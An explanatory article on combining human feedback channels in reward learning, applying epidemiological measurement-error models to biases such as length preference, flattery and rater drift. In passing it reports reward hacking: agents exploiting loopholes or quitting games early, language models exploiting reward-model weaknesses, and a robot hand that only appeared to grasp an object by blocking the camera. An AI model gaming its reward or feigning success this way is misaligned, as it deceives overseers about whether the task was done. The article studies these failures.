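# How to weight demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and critiques when their errors are systematic

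## Why several kinds of feedback cannot simply be averaged

A reward learner is a system that infers a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour, from human feedback. Reward learners come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing them) to collect more reward. Traditionally, an engineer writes the reward function by hand. This is easy for a board game but hard for a household robot or a chatbot, and hand-written rewards tend to have loopholes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Learning the reward from people is an attempt to avoid these problems.

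The best-known application is training language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. This method is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Errors in the feedback matter because of the optimisation step. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that the language model may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of getting better.

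People can express what they want through demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and critiques, and each method has its characteristic errors. Averaging the results does not necessarily cancel those errors. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they measure a person's diet with a questionnaire, a food diary and sometimes a urine test. Part of the disagreement between these measures is systematic, so recruiting more people does not remove it.

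### Four feedback channels

A feedback channel is one kind of human input to a reward learner. All the channels provide evidence about the same unobserved quantity, the true reward.

In a demonstration, a person does the task. For example, a support agent writes the ideal reply to a complaint, or someone steers a robot arm to a cup. In a comparison, the person sees two attempts and picks one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. A rating is a number for a single attempt, such as 7 out of 10. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a mapping from a trajectory (a sequence of situations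 and actions) to a whole number from 1 to 10.

"Critique" can mean either marking the good and bad parts of a behaviour or commenting on it in writing. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a marking method by Cui and Niekum, in which a robot shows a trajectory and a person cuts it into good and bad segments. The person only has to recognise bad behaviour and need not be able to do the task. A written critique is a comment such as "the second paragraph invents a source". Kaufmann and colleagues list binary critique and natural language as separate types of feedback. This separation is worth keeping because a mark is already a label, whereas somebody or something has to interpret a comment before a statistical model can use it.

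Using several kinds of feedback helps because each can fill gaps left by the others. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) mapped the rewards that a learner inferred from each type of feedback in a small grid world. Demonstrations determined the reward along the expert's path but left most of the grid undetermined. Comparisons covered more of the grid but could overrate squares that the agent often passed through on the way to better ones. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about the squares around it.

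### One reward behind every choice

To combine channels, a learner needs a model of how the true reward produces each kind of feedback. The standard one comes from psychology and economics, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, used it to put many types of feedback into a single form. Their proposal is to treat any piece of feedback as a choice. The analyst specifies the set of options the person had, and a "grounding function" that translates each option into a behaviour with a reward. The probability of a choice then follows the Boltzmann model:

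$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, $c$ is the option the person picks, and $c'$ runs over all the options. The grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to the behaviour it stands for, so $r(\psi(c))$ is the reward of the behaviour that $c$ stands for. The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient is $\beta$. When $\beta = 0$, the person picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large, the person picks the best option nearly every time.

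With two options, $y_1$ and $y_2$, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{\beta r(y_1)}}{e^{\beta r(y_1)} + e^{\beta r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the first answer is better by one unit of reward, the person prefers it 73 per cent of the time when $\beta = 1$ and about 95 per cent of the time when $\beta = 3$.

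The formula contains only the difference between the two rewards. As Liu and colleagues note, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. They cannot determine its scale either, because $\beta$ and the reward difference enter only as a product, so a careful judge facing small differences produces the same data as a careless judge facing large ones.

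Jeon and colleagues treat each channel as such a choice. Comparisons are the easy case because the options are the two behaviours shown. A demonstrator chooses from all the behaviours that he or she could have shown, but nobody lists them. The analyst has to guess the set, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. They treat praise for a single attempt as choosing what the robot did, and punishment as choosing what the person had expected it to do. This follows experiments in which people rewarded and punished relative to their expectations. Ten-point ratings need a finer model. Baur and colleagues assume that the rater forms a noisy impression of quality and reports the interval into which it falls, with boundaries that need not be evenly spaced.

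Critiques fit the scheme a little loosely, whether they are given in words or as marked segments. Jeon and colleagues treat a spoken instruction as a choice among possible sentences, each standing for all the behaviours consistent with it. The closest match in their paper to marked segments is a hypothetical "credit assignment" task, in which the person picks the best stretch of a given length. They expect the scheme to cover many types of feedback, though not all.

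Once every channel has a formula of this sort, combining them is a matter of multiplication:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i, \beta_i)$$

The learner searches for the reward function $r$ that makes all $n$ pieces of feedback jointly plausible. Each piece may have its own option set $\mathcal{C}_i$ and its own coefficient $\beta_i$, which researchers can estimate from data. A type of feedback has more influence on the result when it has more observations or a higher $\beta$.

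Joint inference from several kinds of feedback works much better than averaging separately trained reward models. Baur and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. In a grid world with a cliff, where both approaches used demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, averaging scored 54.9 and joint inference scored 100. In a simulated moon landing, averaging scored 59.9 and joint inference scored 93.5. Separately trained reward models have different scales, so averaging them mixes units. Joint inference removes that problem.

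The product formula assumes that the same reward drives every choice, with some noise, and that the errors in different pieces of feedback are independent given that reward. In the experiments, both assumptions hold more or less by construction. Baur and colleagues generated their feedback artificially and tested some wrong assumptions, mostly about how noisy a channel was. When the learner used all four types of feedback, it kept at least 90 per cent of its performance if the wrong assumption concerned comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38 to 50 per cent if it concerned demonstrations. They leave real human feedback, with its systematic biases, to future work. Metz and colleagues also used simulated feedback, which they perturbed with random noise. Random noise does not represent people who consistently prefer the wrong thing, and reward learning has mostly not developed the vocabulary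 to describe them.

### Types of measurement error

Epidemiology has three basic models of measurement error, which appear in the US National Cancer Institute's *Measurement Error*, a primer for nutrition researchers. In the notation used here, $R$ is the true reward of an item, $M$ is the measurement from a feedback channel, and $e$ is a random error that averages zero.

**Classical error** is pure noise around the truth:

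$$M = R + e, \quad e \text{ independent of } R$$

If a rater scores the same answer 6 one day and 8 another, and their scores would average out to the true value, their error is classical. Classical error makes scores more spread out than the true values.

**Berkson error** runs the other way round:

$$R = M + e, \quad e \text{ independent of } M$$

Occupational health researchers introduce Berkson error when they assign every worker in a group the group's average exposure, because individual exposures vary around that average. The same error arises in feedback when a reviewer reads a batch of twenty answers and gives the batch its correct average score, which the developers then attach to each answer. The measurements then vary less than the true values. Classical error looks similar but behaves very differently in an analysis. The National Cancer Institute warns that a correction designed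 for classical error can make an estimate worse than no correction when the error is really Berkson.

**Linear systematic error** adds a consistent distortion:

$$M = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 R + e$$

The constant $\alpha_0$ shifts all measurements by the same amount, and $\alpha_1$ stretches or compresses the scale. Self-reported diet usually has a positive $\alpha_0$ and an $\alpha_1$ below 1, so people who eat little report too much and people who eat a lot report too little. A rater who avoids both ends of the scale produces the same pattern, giving terrible answers a 4 and superb ones a 7. If the learner uses only differences between scores from the same rater, the shift does little harm because $\alpha_0$ cancels, but the compression remains.

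People also have individual shifts. Asking the same person again does not help with these, because the second measurement repeats the bias of the first. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, show formally that repeated measurements with the same instrument cannot identify the shift, the slope or the correlation between the errors. High agreement between a rater's first and second pass is therefore evidence of low noise, but not of low bias.

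**Differential error** depends on some further variable that matters to the analysis. Call it $g$:

$$M = \alpha_0(g) + \alpha_1(g)\, R + e$$

Suppose the old policy's answers deserve an average rating of 7.0 and the new policy's deserve 7.2. Suppose also that raters score the old answers correctly but inflate the new ones by 5 per cent, perhaps because the new style is more fluent. The new policy then averages 7.56. The measured improvement is 0.56, almost three times the real improvement of 0.2, even though the raters' error on any single answer is small.

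**Correlated errors** involve two measurements at once:

$$M_1 = R + e_1, \quad M_2 = R + e_2, \quad \text{corr}(e_1, e_2) = \rho \neq 0$$

van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give the example of people who misreport both whether they kept to an exercise programme and how much they weigh afterwards. In feedback, the same liking for long answers can raise an answer's rating and also win it comparisons. The two channels agree, and the agreement looks like confirmation. If the errors were independent and equally large, averaging two measurements would halve the error variance. In general the average retains a share $(1 + \rho)/2$ of it, so at $\rho = 0.8$ the second channel removes only a tenth. This is exactly the independence that the product formula takes for granted.

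### Feedback is usually the outcome

Epidemiological methods for correcting measurement error cannot be applied to reward learning unchanged, because the error tends to be in a different part of the regression. A typical nutrition study uses a regression to predict an outcome, such as a disease, from explanatory variables, such as fibre intake. Doctors diagnose the disease fairly reliably, but people misreport how much fibre they eat. Most correction methods address errors in the explanatory variables. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* gives two reasons for this focus: exposures to food and toxins are hard to measure, and estimates are especially vulnerable to errors in them.

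Reward learning reverses this. Liu and colleagues show that, when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes). The explanatory variables are the differences between the two answers' features, which are known exactly. The outcome is the human verdict, which contains the error. The consequences for a linear regression with one explanatory variable are as follows.

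| Type of error | If it affects the explanatory variable | If it affects the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Estimated effect shrinks towards zero | No bias, less precision |
| Berkson | No bias | Bias |
| Linear systematic | Effect usually shrinks, but can grow | Effect is multiplied by $\alpha_1$ |
| Differential | Bias in either direction | Bias in either direction |

The shrinkage in the first row is called attenuation, and its factor is $\lambda = \text{var}(R) / (\text{var}(R) + \text{var}(e))$. Noise $e$ with the same variance as the true value $R$ therefore halves the estimated effect. Doubling every coefficient in a regression of ratings on answer features, as a correction for attenuation, would bias estimates that were unbiased.

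In *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated less accurate blood tests for a trial in which iron supplements had raised pregnant women's haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. Classical error left the average estimate at about 6.9, but raised the chance of missing the effect from roughly 20 to 38 per cent. A test that read 5 per cent too high for everyone raised the estimate only to 7.2. When the test read 5 per cent too high for the supplement group alone, the estimate rose to 13.3, because the error then applied to the whole haemoglobin level, about 120, and not just to the difference between the groups. Even if the supplements had done nothing, such a trial would have reported an effect 48 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies when a rater scores two policies and overrates only one, as in the example of the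 fluent new policy.

The table's outcome column also needs checking before it is applied to comparisons, because van Smeden and colleagues give the "no bias" result for continuous measurements, and a comparison is a yes-or-no verdict. In a 2017 study, Christiano and colleagues simulated human error by flipping each verdict with a probability of 10 per cent. If an error-free judge would prefer the first answer in a pair 90 per cent of the time, the reward difference is 2.20 at $\beta = 1$. After the flips, the first answer wins 82 per cent of the time, and a learner that ignores the flips infers a difference of 1.52. For a closer pair, at 60 per cent, the inferred difference falls from 0.41 to 0.32. Large differences shrink proportionally more than small ones, so no single value of $\beta$ can correct for the distortion. The learner still ranks the answers in the right order, but it gets the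 relative sizes of the differences wrong, and more comparisons will not fix this even though the flips are random.

Feedback is sometimes an explanatory variable, as when an analyst corrects ordinary ratings by using them to predict an expert's verdict. Epidemiologists developed most of their tools for this situation.

### A thousand ratings or 25 expert judgements

Suppose a developer wants to know the true reward of one type of answer. There are 1,000 ratings from ordinary raters, who on average score it 0.3 too high, and 25 judgements from experts with no bias. Individual scores vary equally in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1, and all are independent. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth. For the mean of $n$ scores it is the squared bias plus the variance divided by $n$:

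$$\text{ratings: } 0.3^2 + \frac{1}{1000} = 0.091 \qquad\qquad \text{experts: } 0^2 + \frac{1}{25} = 0.04$$

The twelve experts have less than half the error of the ratings, with a fortieth of the data. Nearly all of the ratings' error is the 0.09 from bias, which no number of extra ratings would remove, so the experts would still be more accurate however many ratings were collected. A larger sample brings an estimate closer to the value it converges to, which may not be the true one. The belief that large samples make up for measurement error is the first of five myths listed by van Smeden and colleagues.

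Pooling all 1,025 scores gives an error of 0.087, hardly better than the ratings alone, because the ratings make up 97.6 per cent of the pool. Individual scores are equally noisy in both groups, so weighting each source by its precision, the standard remedy for unequal noise, produces the same weights of 97.6 and 2.4 per cent. The ratings should get some weight, but well under half.

All of this depends on the ratings having a bias of 0.3. If the bias were below about 0.2, the ratings would have been the better source, and the developer cannot tell from the 1,000 ratings alone which case applies.

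## List the systematic errors of each channel

A developer can often predict which errors a channel will have before measuring its bias. An error profile records these predictions in writing for one channel. For each error, it gives the direction, what makes the error larger or smaller, and which other channels share it.

These entries correspond to quantities in the error models above. The direction is the sign of $\alpha_0$, or whether $\alpha_1$ lies above or below 1. The circumstances are the variable $g$, and a shared error appears as a correlation $\rho$ between two channels. Comparisons produce a verdict and not a score, so their errors need a formula of their own. One option is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry model. For a judge who likes long answers:

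$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)] + \gamma\,[\ell(y_1) - \ell(y_2)]\big)$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the length of answer $y$, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the judge prefers longer answers. If $\gamma$ is positive and the learner leaves out the length term, it treats length as part of the reward. A rater with the same preference adds a similar term to every rating.

Good evidence for a profile is scarcer than it looks. High scores for long answers do not prove a bias toward length, because long answers may be better. To show a bias, a study has to vary length while keeping quality roughly fixed, or compare the verdicts with a standard that length does not affect. Many studies also have no outside participants. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of work on learning from preferences between 2012 and 2024,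 which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

### Demonstrations

People often cannot demonstrate what they want. Suppose somebody steers a robot arm towards a cup with a joystick that moves one joint at a time, so the arm has to zigzag. A learner that wrongly assumes the person could have chosen a smooth path will conclude that the person likes zigzags.

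*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) compared how people drove in a simulator with how they wanted an autonomous car to drive. They tended to want the car to drive more defensively than they did, in a style they mistakenly believed was their own. A car that learned from its owner's driving would therefore be too aggressive for its owner.

Short-sighted planning causes a different error. Suppose one option is worth 5 now, and another is worth 2 now and 10 later. A demonstrator who overlooks the later part takes the first option, and a learner that assumes careful planning concludes that the later outcome is worth less than 3. The error should grow with the length of the task. It may not be confined to demonstrations, because a person who overlooks a distant consequence while acting may also overlook it while judging someone else's attempt.

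Written demonstrations probably have errors too. A support agent with five minutes per complaint will write a shorter and plainer reply than they would most like to read. If so, demonstrations favour short answers, while comparisons and ratings, as described below, tend to favour long ones. This is an inference from working conditions, not a measurement. The evidence on demonstrations is thin. The driving result covers one task, Kharyal and colleagues mention only in passing that others have found demonstrations slow and difficult to give, and researchers have often simulated short-sighted demonstrators instead of observing real ones. This gap matters because, in the experiments of Baur and colleagues, the learner lost far more from a wrong assumption about demonstrations than from one about any other channel.

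### Comparisons

**Length.** The clearest evidence that length biases comparisons comes from an experiment with lawyers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate, and asked practising lawyers to compare them. Always choosing the longer document would have identified the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent documents and had the model lengthen the weaker ones. Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 judgements on the new pairs. The excellent document won 43.7 per cent of these comparisons, down from 70.3 per cent of the original ones.

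The formula above turns these percentages into an estimate of the bias. On the scale of reward differences at $\beta = 1$, a win rate of 70.3 per cent corresponds to a lead of 0.86, and 43.7 per cent corresponds to a deficit of 0.25. If the rewriting reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else, then:

$$\text{quality} + \text{length} = 0.86, \qquad \text{quality} - \text{length} = -0.25$$

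The solution is 0.30 for quality and 0.56 for length, so about two thirds of the original lead was associated with length. Yang and colleagues reach almost the same share by working directly with percentages. They warn that this share may not all be bias, because a longer document may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have improved it in other ways. The estimate is also rough, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in the win rate runs from 11 to 41 percentage points.

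The preference for length varies, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. In the lawyers' original comparisons, a larger difference in length did not make the longer document more likely to win, so the lawyers may have responded to which document was longer and not to how much longer it was. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language feedback, found that people tended to favour the longer answer when the difference was moderate but the shorter one when it was very large. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no clear difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, but the answers came from a small model and were limited to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have left little room for the bias to appear.

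**Flattery.** People also reward agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. This error depends on whether the prompt reveals a view, so a developer could look for it by removing the opinion from a sample of prompts, asking people to compare the same answers again, and checking whether the verdicts change.

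**What the judge cannot see.** A comparison can reflect only what the judge notices. In OpenAI's 2017 work on learning from comparisons, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Errors in text can be just as hard to see. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined comparisons of answers to clinical cases and found that the winning answers were systematically longer, and that a higher preference score went with a lower score on criteria that matter for patient safety. In such a case, the comparisons are misleading about safety. The error depends on how much time, expertise and access the judge has, so any other channel that uses the same judge under the same conditions will share it.

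**Strength of preference.** A plain comparison does not record how much better the winner was. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice would both win nearly every comparison, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign them roughly the same value. Small but obvious improvements therefore get too much weight.

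Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from comparisons alone. In their proof, model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and model B gives the better answer to a request for a poem. Two developers agree on both verdicts, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm will recommend the same model to both, and one of them will get the wrong model.

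Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements, which took them roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than plain comparisons. In a small test, annotators judged individual answers from two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. An algorithm that used the stated payments favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for one that used only which answer won. This is encouraging, but no money changed hands, and the same people supplied both the payments and the overall verdicts. The test therefore shows that the payments matched the annotators' own opinions better, not that those opinions were unbiased.

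A win in a comparison can reflect a stronger or weaker preference. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which 94 people both scored answers on a 100-point scale and chose between them. Some read the answers and others heard them. When readers declared a winner, its score was on average 42 points above the loser's, compared with 28 points for listeners. A learner that pools both groups treats these wins as equivalent.

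Many developers already ask whether an answer is "slightly" or "much" better, but the plain Bradley–Terry model cannot use this information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually add it by hand, for example by requiring a reward difference of 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better". The paper proposes learning these thresholds from the data instead. On new comparisons, its models predicted the strength of preference to within one level about 85 per cent of the time. These predictions are of the strength that people report, which may itself be inaccurate.

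### Ratings

Ratings keep some information about strength of preference, but people use rating scales differently. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate the movements of two simulated robots and let them choose how many levels to use. The participants used between 4 and 12 levels, and some used certain levels for only one movement. They also often gave different ratings to movements that scored about the same on the task's built-in reward. These differences could equally reflect errors or preferences that the built-in reward leaves out, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Kharyal and colleagues' method learned successfully from these ratings, so uneven use of the scale does not necessarily prevent learning. With only eight participants, the study shows that rating habits vary but provides little evidence of how common each habit is.

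Differences between raters become a bias when the raters do not see the same mix of answers. Suppose a generous rater averages 5.8 and a strict rater averages 4.2 on answers of the same quality. If the generous rater happens to score 70 per cent of the new policy's answers and 30 per cent of the old policy's, the averages are:

$$\text{new: } 0.7 \times 5.8 + 0.3 \times 4.2 = 5.32 \qquad\qquad \text{old: } 0.3 \times 5.8 + 0.7 \times 4.2 = 4.68$$

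The new policy appears to be 0.64 points better although nothing has changed. This differential error comes entirely from how the developer assigned the work. Comparisons avoid it because one person sees both answers.

Ratings also tend to bunch at the top of the scale. In the data of Bansal and colleagues, about 80 per cent of ratings on a seven-point scale were above 4, and a large share were 7. A rater who has given a good answer 7 cannot rate a superb one higher, so $\alpha_1$ falls below 1 at the top. A detailed scoring guide does not necessarily solve the problem. Yang and colleagues gave their lawyers a checklist for each task, written by legal experts, but on about three quarters of the criteria, documents of different quality received the same score.

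Ratings show the same preference for length as comparisons. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more rating points, while lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more and refusals or disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, longer answers also received higher ratings, more so in text than in audio. Neither result separates length from quality, which the lawyers' experiment attempted to do. Still, the direction is the same as in comparisons, so a developer should assume that the two channels share this error until a test shows otherwise.

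A rater's standards may also **drift** over time. Kharyal and colleagues refer to quality-of-life research in which people adjust their internal standards as their circumstances change. A similar adjustment seems likely when a rater sees a model steadily improve, so an answer that earned a 6 in January may earn a 4 in June. The direction of drift is less predictable when the work itself causes it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful or distressing annotation work may alter what people reward, for instance by making immediate emotional reassurance more attractive. They call this rater state bias.

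Suppose rested judges prefer a measured reply to a reassuring one by one unit of reward, and exhausted judges prefer the reassuring reply by the same amount. The measured reply then wins 73 per cent of comparisons with rested judges and 27 per cent with exhausted ones. If a third of the judgements come from exhausted people, it wins 58 per cent overall, and the learner infers a difference of 0.31 instead of 1. This happens even if every judge works independently. If a whole team becomes exhausted at once, high agreement between its members also stops being a sign of quality.

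This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer an audit procedure, five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that there is less direct evidence for people who compare ordinary answers. The audit would also need records that developers rarely publish, such as workload, breaks and what each person saw earlier in the day. These records belong in a profile even before anyone has shown that they matter, because they take little effort to keep at the time and can't be reconstructed later.

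### Critiques

A critique leaves out most of what the critic could have mentioned. If a reviewer writes only that the second paragraph invents a source, the other paragraphs may be sound, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. Treating silence as approval therefore favours answers whose faults are hard to find or tedious to explain. Requiring the critic to label every part of an answer reduces this problem, but it does not help with faults the critic fails to notice. The same person will probably also miss those faults when rating or comparing answers.

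Critics may also be too positive. In experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal, published in 2008 as *Teachable Robots*, people trained a simulated kitchen robot by rewarding and punishing it. They gave more reward than punishment, and they used some rewards to encourage the robot's next action rather than judge its last one. A learner that treats every reward as feedback on past behaviour will misinterpret this encouragement.

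The meaning of praise also changes as the learner improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that trainers could give the same decision positive or negative feedback depending on the learner's current policy. Suppose a robot arm stops 30 centimetres from a cup. A trainer may praise this on the first day, when the arm usually goes nowhere near the cup, and criticise it a month later. Both reactions are sensible as judgements of progress, but a learner that treats them as judgements of absolute quality will overrate early attempts and underrate later ones. This is differential error with the current policy as $g$, and it resembles drift in ratings closely enough that the two channels may share this error.

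The evidence for critiques is weaker than for comparisons or ratings. Both these experiments used simple rewards and punishments for simulated or robotic learners. It is reasonable to guess that people who comment on a chatbot's answers have the same habits. Selective mention is supported only by argument.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Ratings and comparisons of the same answers should agree if both measure the same reward. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of answers. They converted each pair's ratings into a preference, counting equal ratings as a tie, and checked it against the direct comparison. The two agreed on only 40.6 per cent of the pairs.

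| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: answer 1** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: answer 2** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement involves a tie on one side. But the ratings and the comparison favoured opposite answers on 14.2 per cent of the pairs, which is about a third of the pairs on which both methods produced a winner.

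Random error could explain much of this disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well people agreed with one another on comparisons alone. They gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. The same rule applied to the table above gives 63.1 per cent (40.6 plus half of 45.0), so ratings agreed with comparisons about as well as comparisons agreed with other comparisons. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they combine the annotators' answers in different ways, but the 40.6 per cent on its own is not evidence that ratings and comparisons measure different things.

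Experimental economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, because people often choose one gamble and then put a higher price on the other. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes the classic test. Researchers count the people who choose the safer gamble but value the riskier one more, and compare them with those who do the opposite. A marked imbalance suggests that the method of asking matters, although noise can complicate the comparison. The same approach would work for feedback. In the table above, "answer 1" and "answer 2" are arbitrary labels, so the balance between 7.8 and 6.4 per cent is not evidence for or against bias. If an analyst relabelled the answers as "longer" and "shorter", an imbalance would suggest that one channel favours length more than the other.

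Some of the disagreement may also arise because different people gave the ratings and the rankings. Bansal and colleagues suggest this when they mention "the annotators responsible for rankings" in explaining one example. Later studies have controlled for this better. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 art experts each to rate and compare the same 50 Chinese paintings. Agreement between experts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. Comparisons kept their advantage when both methods used the same number of judgements. Ratings were still useful, because comparisons alone could not show what a score of 4 meant. Zhao and colleagues used paintings with consistent ratings to fix the scale and comparisons to order the paintings on it.

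Comparisons also did better in the lawyers' study. Individual comparisons picked the higher-quality document 67 per cent of the time, while checklist scores put it ahead 54 per cent of the time. When the judgements for each task were pooled, their average correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for the checklist. But the intended order was almost the same as the order of length, so a judge who always preferred the longer document would have scored nearly perfectly. Zhao and colleagues' measure has a related weakness, because experts who share a bias also agree with one another. Both studies are evidence that comparisons are less noisy than ratings, but neither shows that they are less biased.

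The choice of channel can also determine which policy appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by a language model, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, selecting with the comparison-trained model raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and selecting with the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained model. The second difference is small, but the pattern suggests that a developer who trains and tests with the same channel may mistake that channel's bias for an improvement.

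### What if there is no preference to measure?

All of this assumes that a true reward exists and that each channel misses it in some way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that this is often false. In a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, many people answered the same political question so differently on separate occasions that their answers looked almost random. People without an opinion often give an answer anyway, to be helpful or to avoid seeming ignorant. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If a person has no preference, the error model has no $R$ to compare $M$ with.

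In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who saw a chatbot respond to "Hello" with a standard greeting on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They collected 44 cases in which someone had given identical material scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as reflecting no real preference and 14 as reflecting preferences formed on the spot. Because they selected the cases for their inconsistency, these proportions do not show how common such answers are in general.

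In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, some prompts had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7 per cent of 281 such cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rephrased version of it. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts.

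The last result shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not which verdicts were right. An annotator who gives nearly every prompt a 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so high ratings and high consistency could be correlated simply because the scale ends at 100. Consistent annotators can also make the same mistake every time. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would produce a better reward model.

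One reply to their argument is that unstable answers are just noisy answers. If somebody chooses A over B in 75 per cent of situations, they have a weak preference for A, and a low $\beta$ represents it well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many preferences that people form on the spot, but they object to applying it to answers that reflect no preference or that follow the wording of the question. They also accept that many everyday judgements, particularly those between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer, probably reflect stable preferences. So the disagreement is about how many judgements are of each type.

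Asking people to make the same comparisons twice cannot show whether they have a mild preference in every pair or a firm preference in some pairs and none in the rest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. Leaving ties aside, this result has at least two explanations. People may have had a mild preference in every pair and followed it 80 per cent of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Or they may have had a firm preference in 36 per cent of the pairs and chosen at random in the rest, since $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$. A third session would not help, because both explanations predict the same answer all three times in 52 per cent of pairs. With four sessions the predictions differ, at 41 and 44 per cent, but a study would need a great many pairs to detect so small a difference.

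Looking at which judgements are unstable is more practical. In the same study, people repeated 74 per cent of their strong preferences and 59 per cent of their slight ones. With only 75 comparisons, this difference could be due to chance, but one would expect it, and it suggests asking people how strong their preferences are even if the learner uses only the winner. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) likewise found that graduate students were less consistent when they compared complex, high-quality answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small subset of items and varying the wording or order of others. This shows which types of question produce answers that carry little information, but it cannot detect people who consistently understand "helpful" in different ways.

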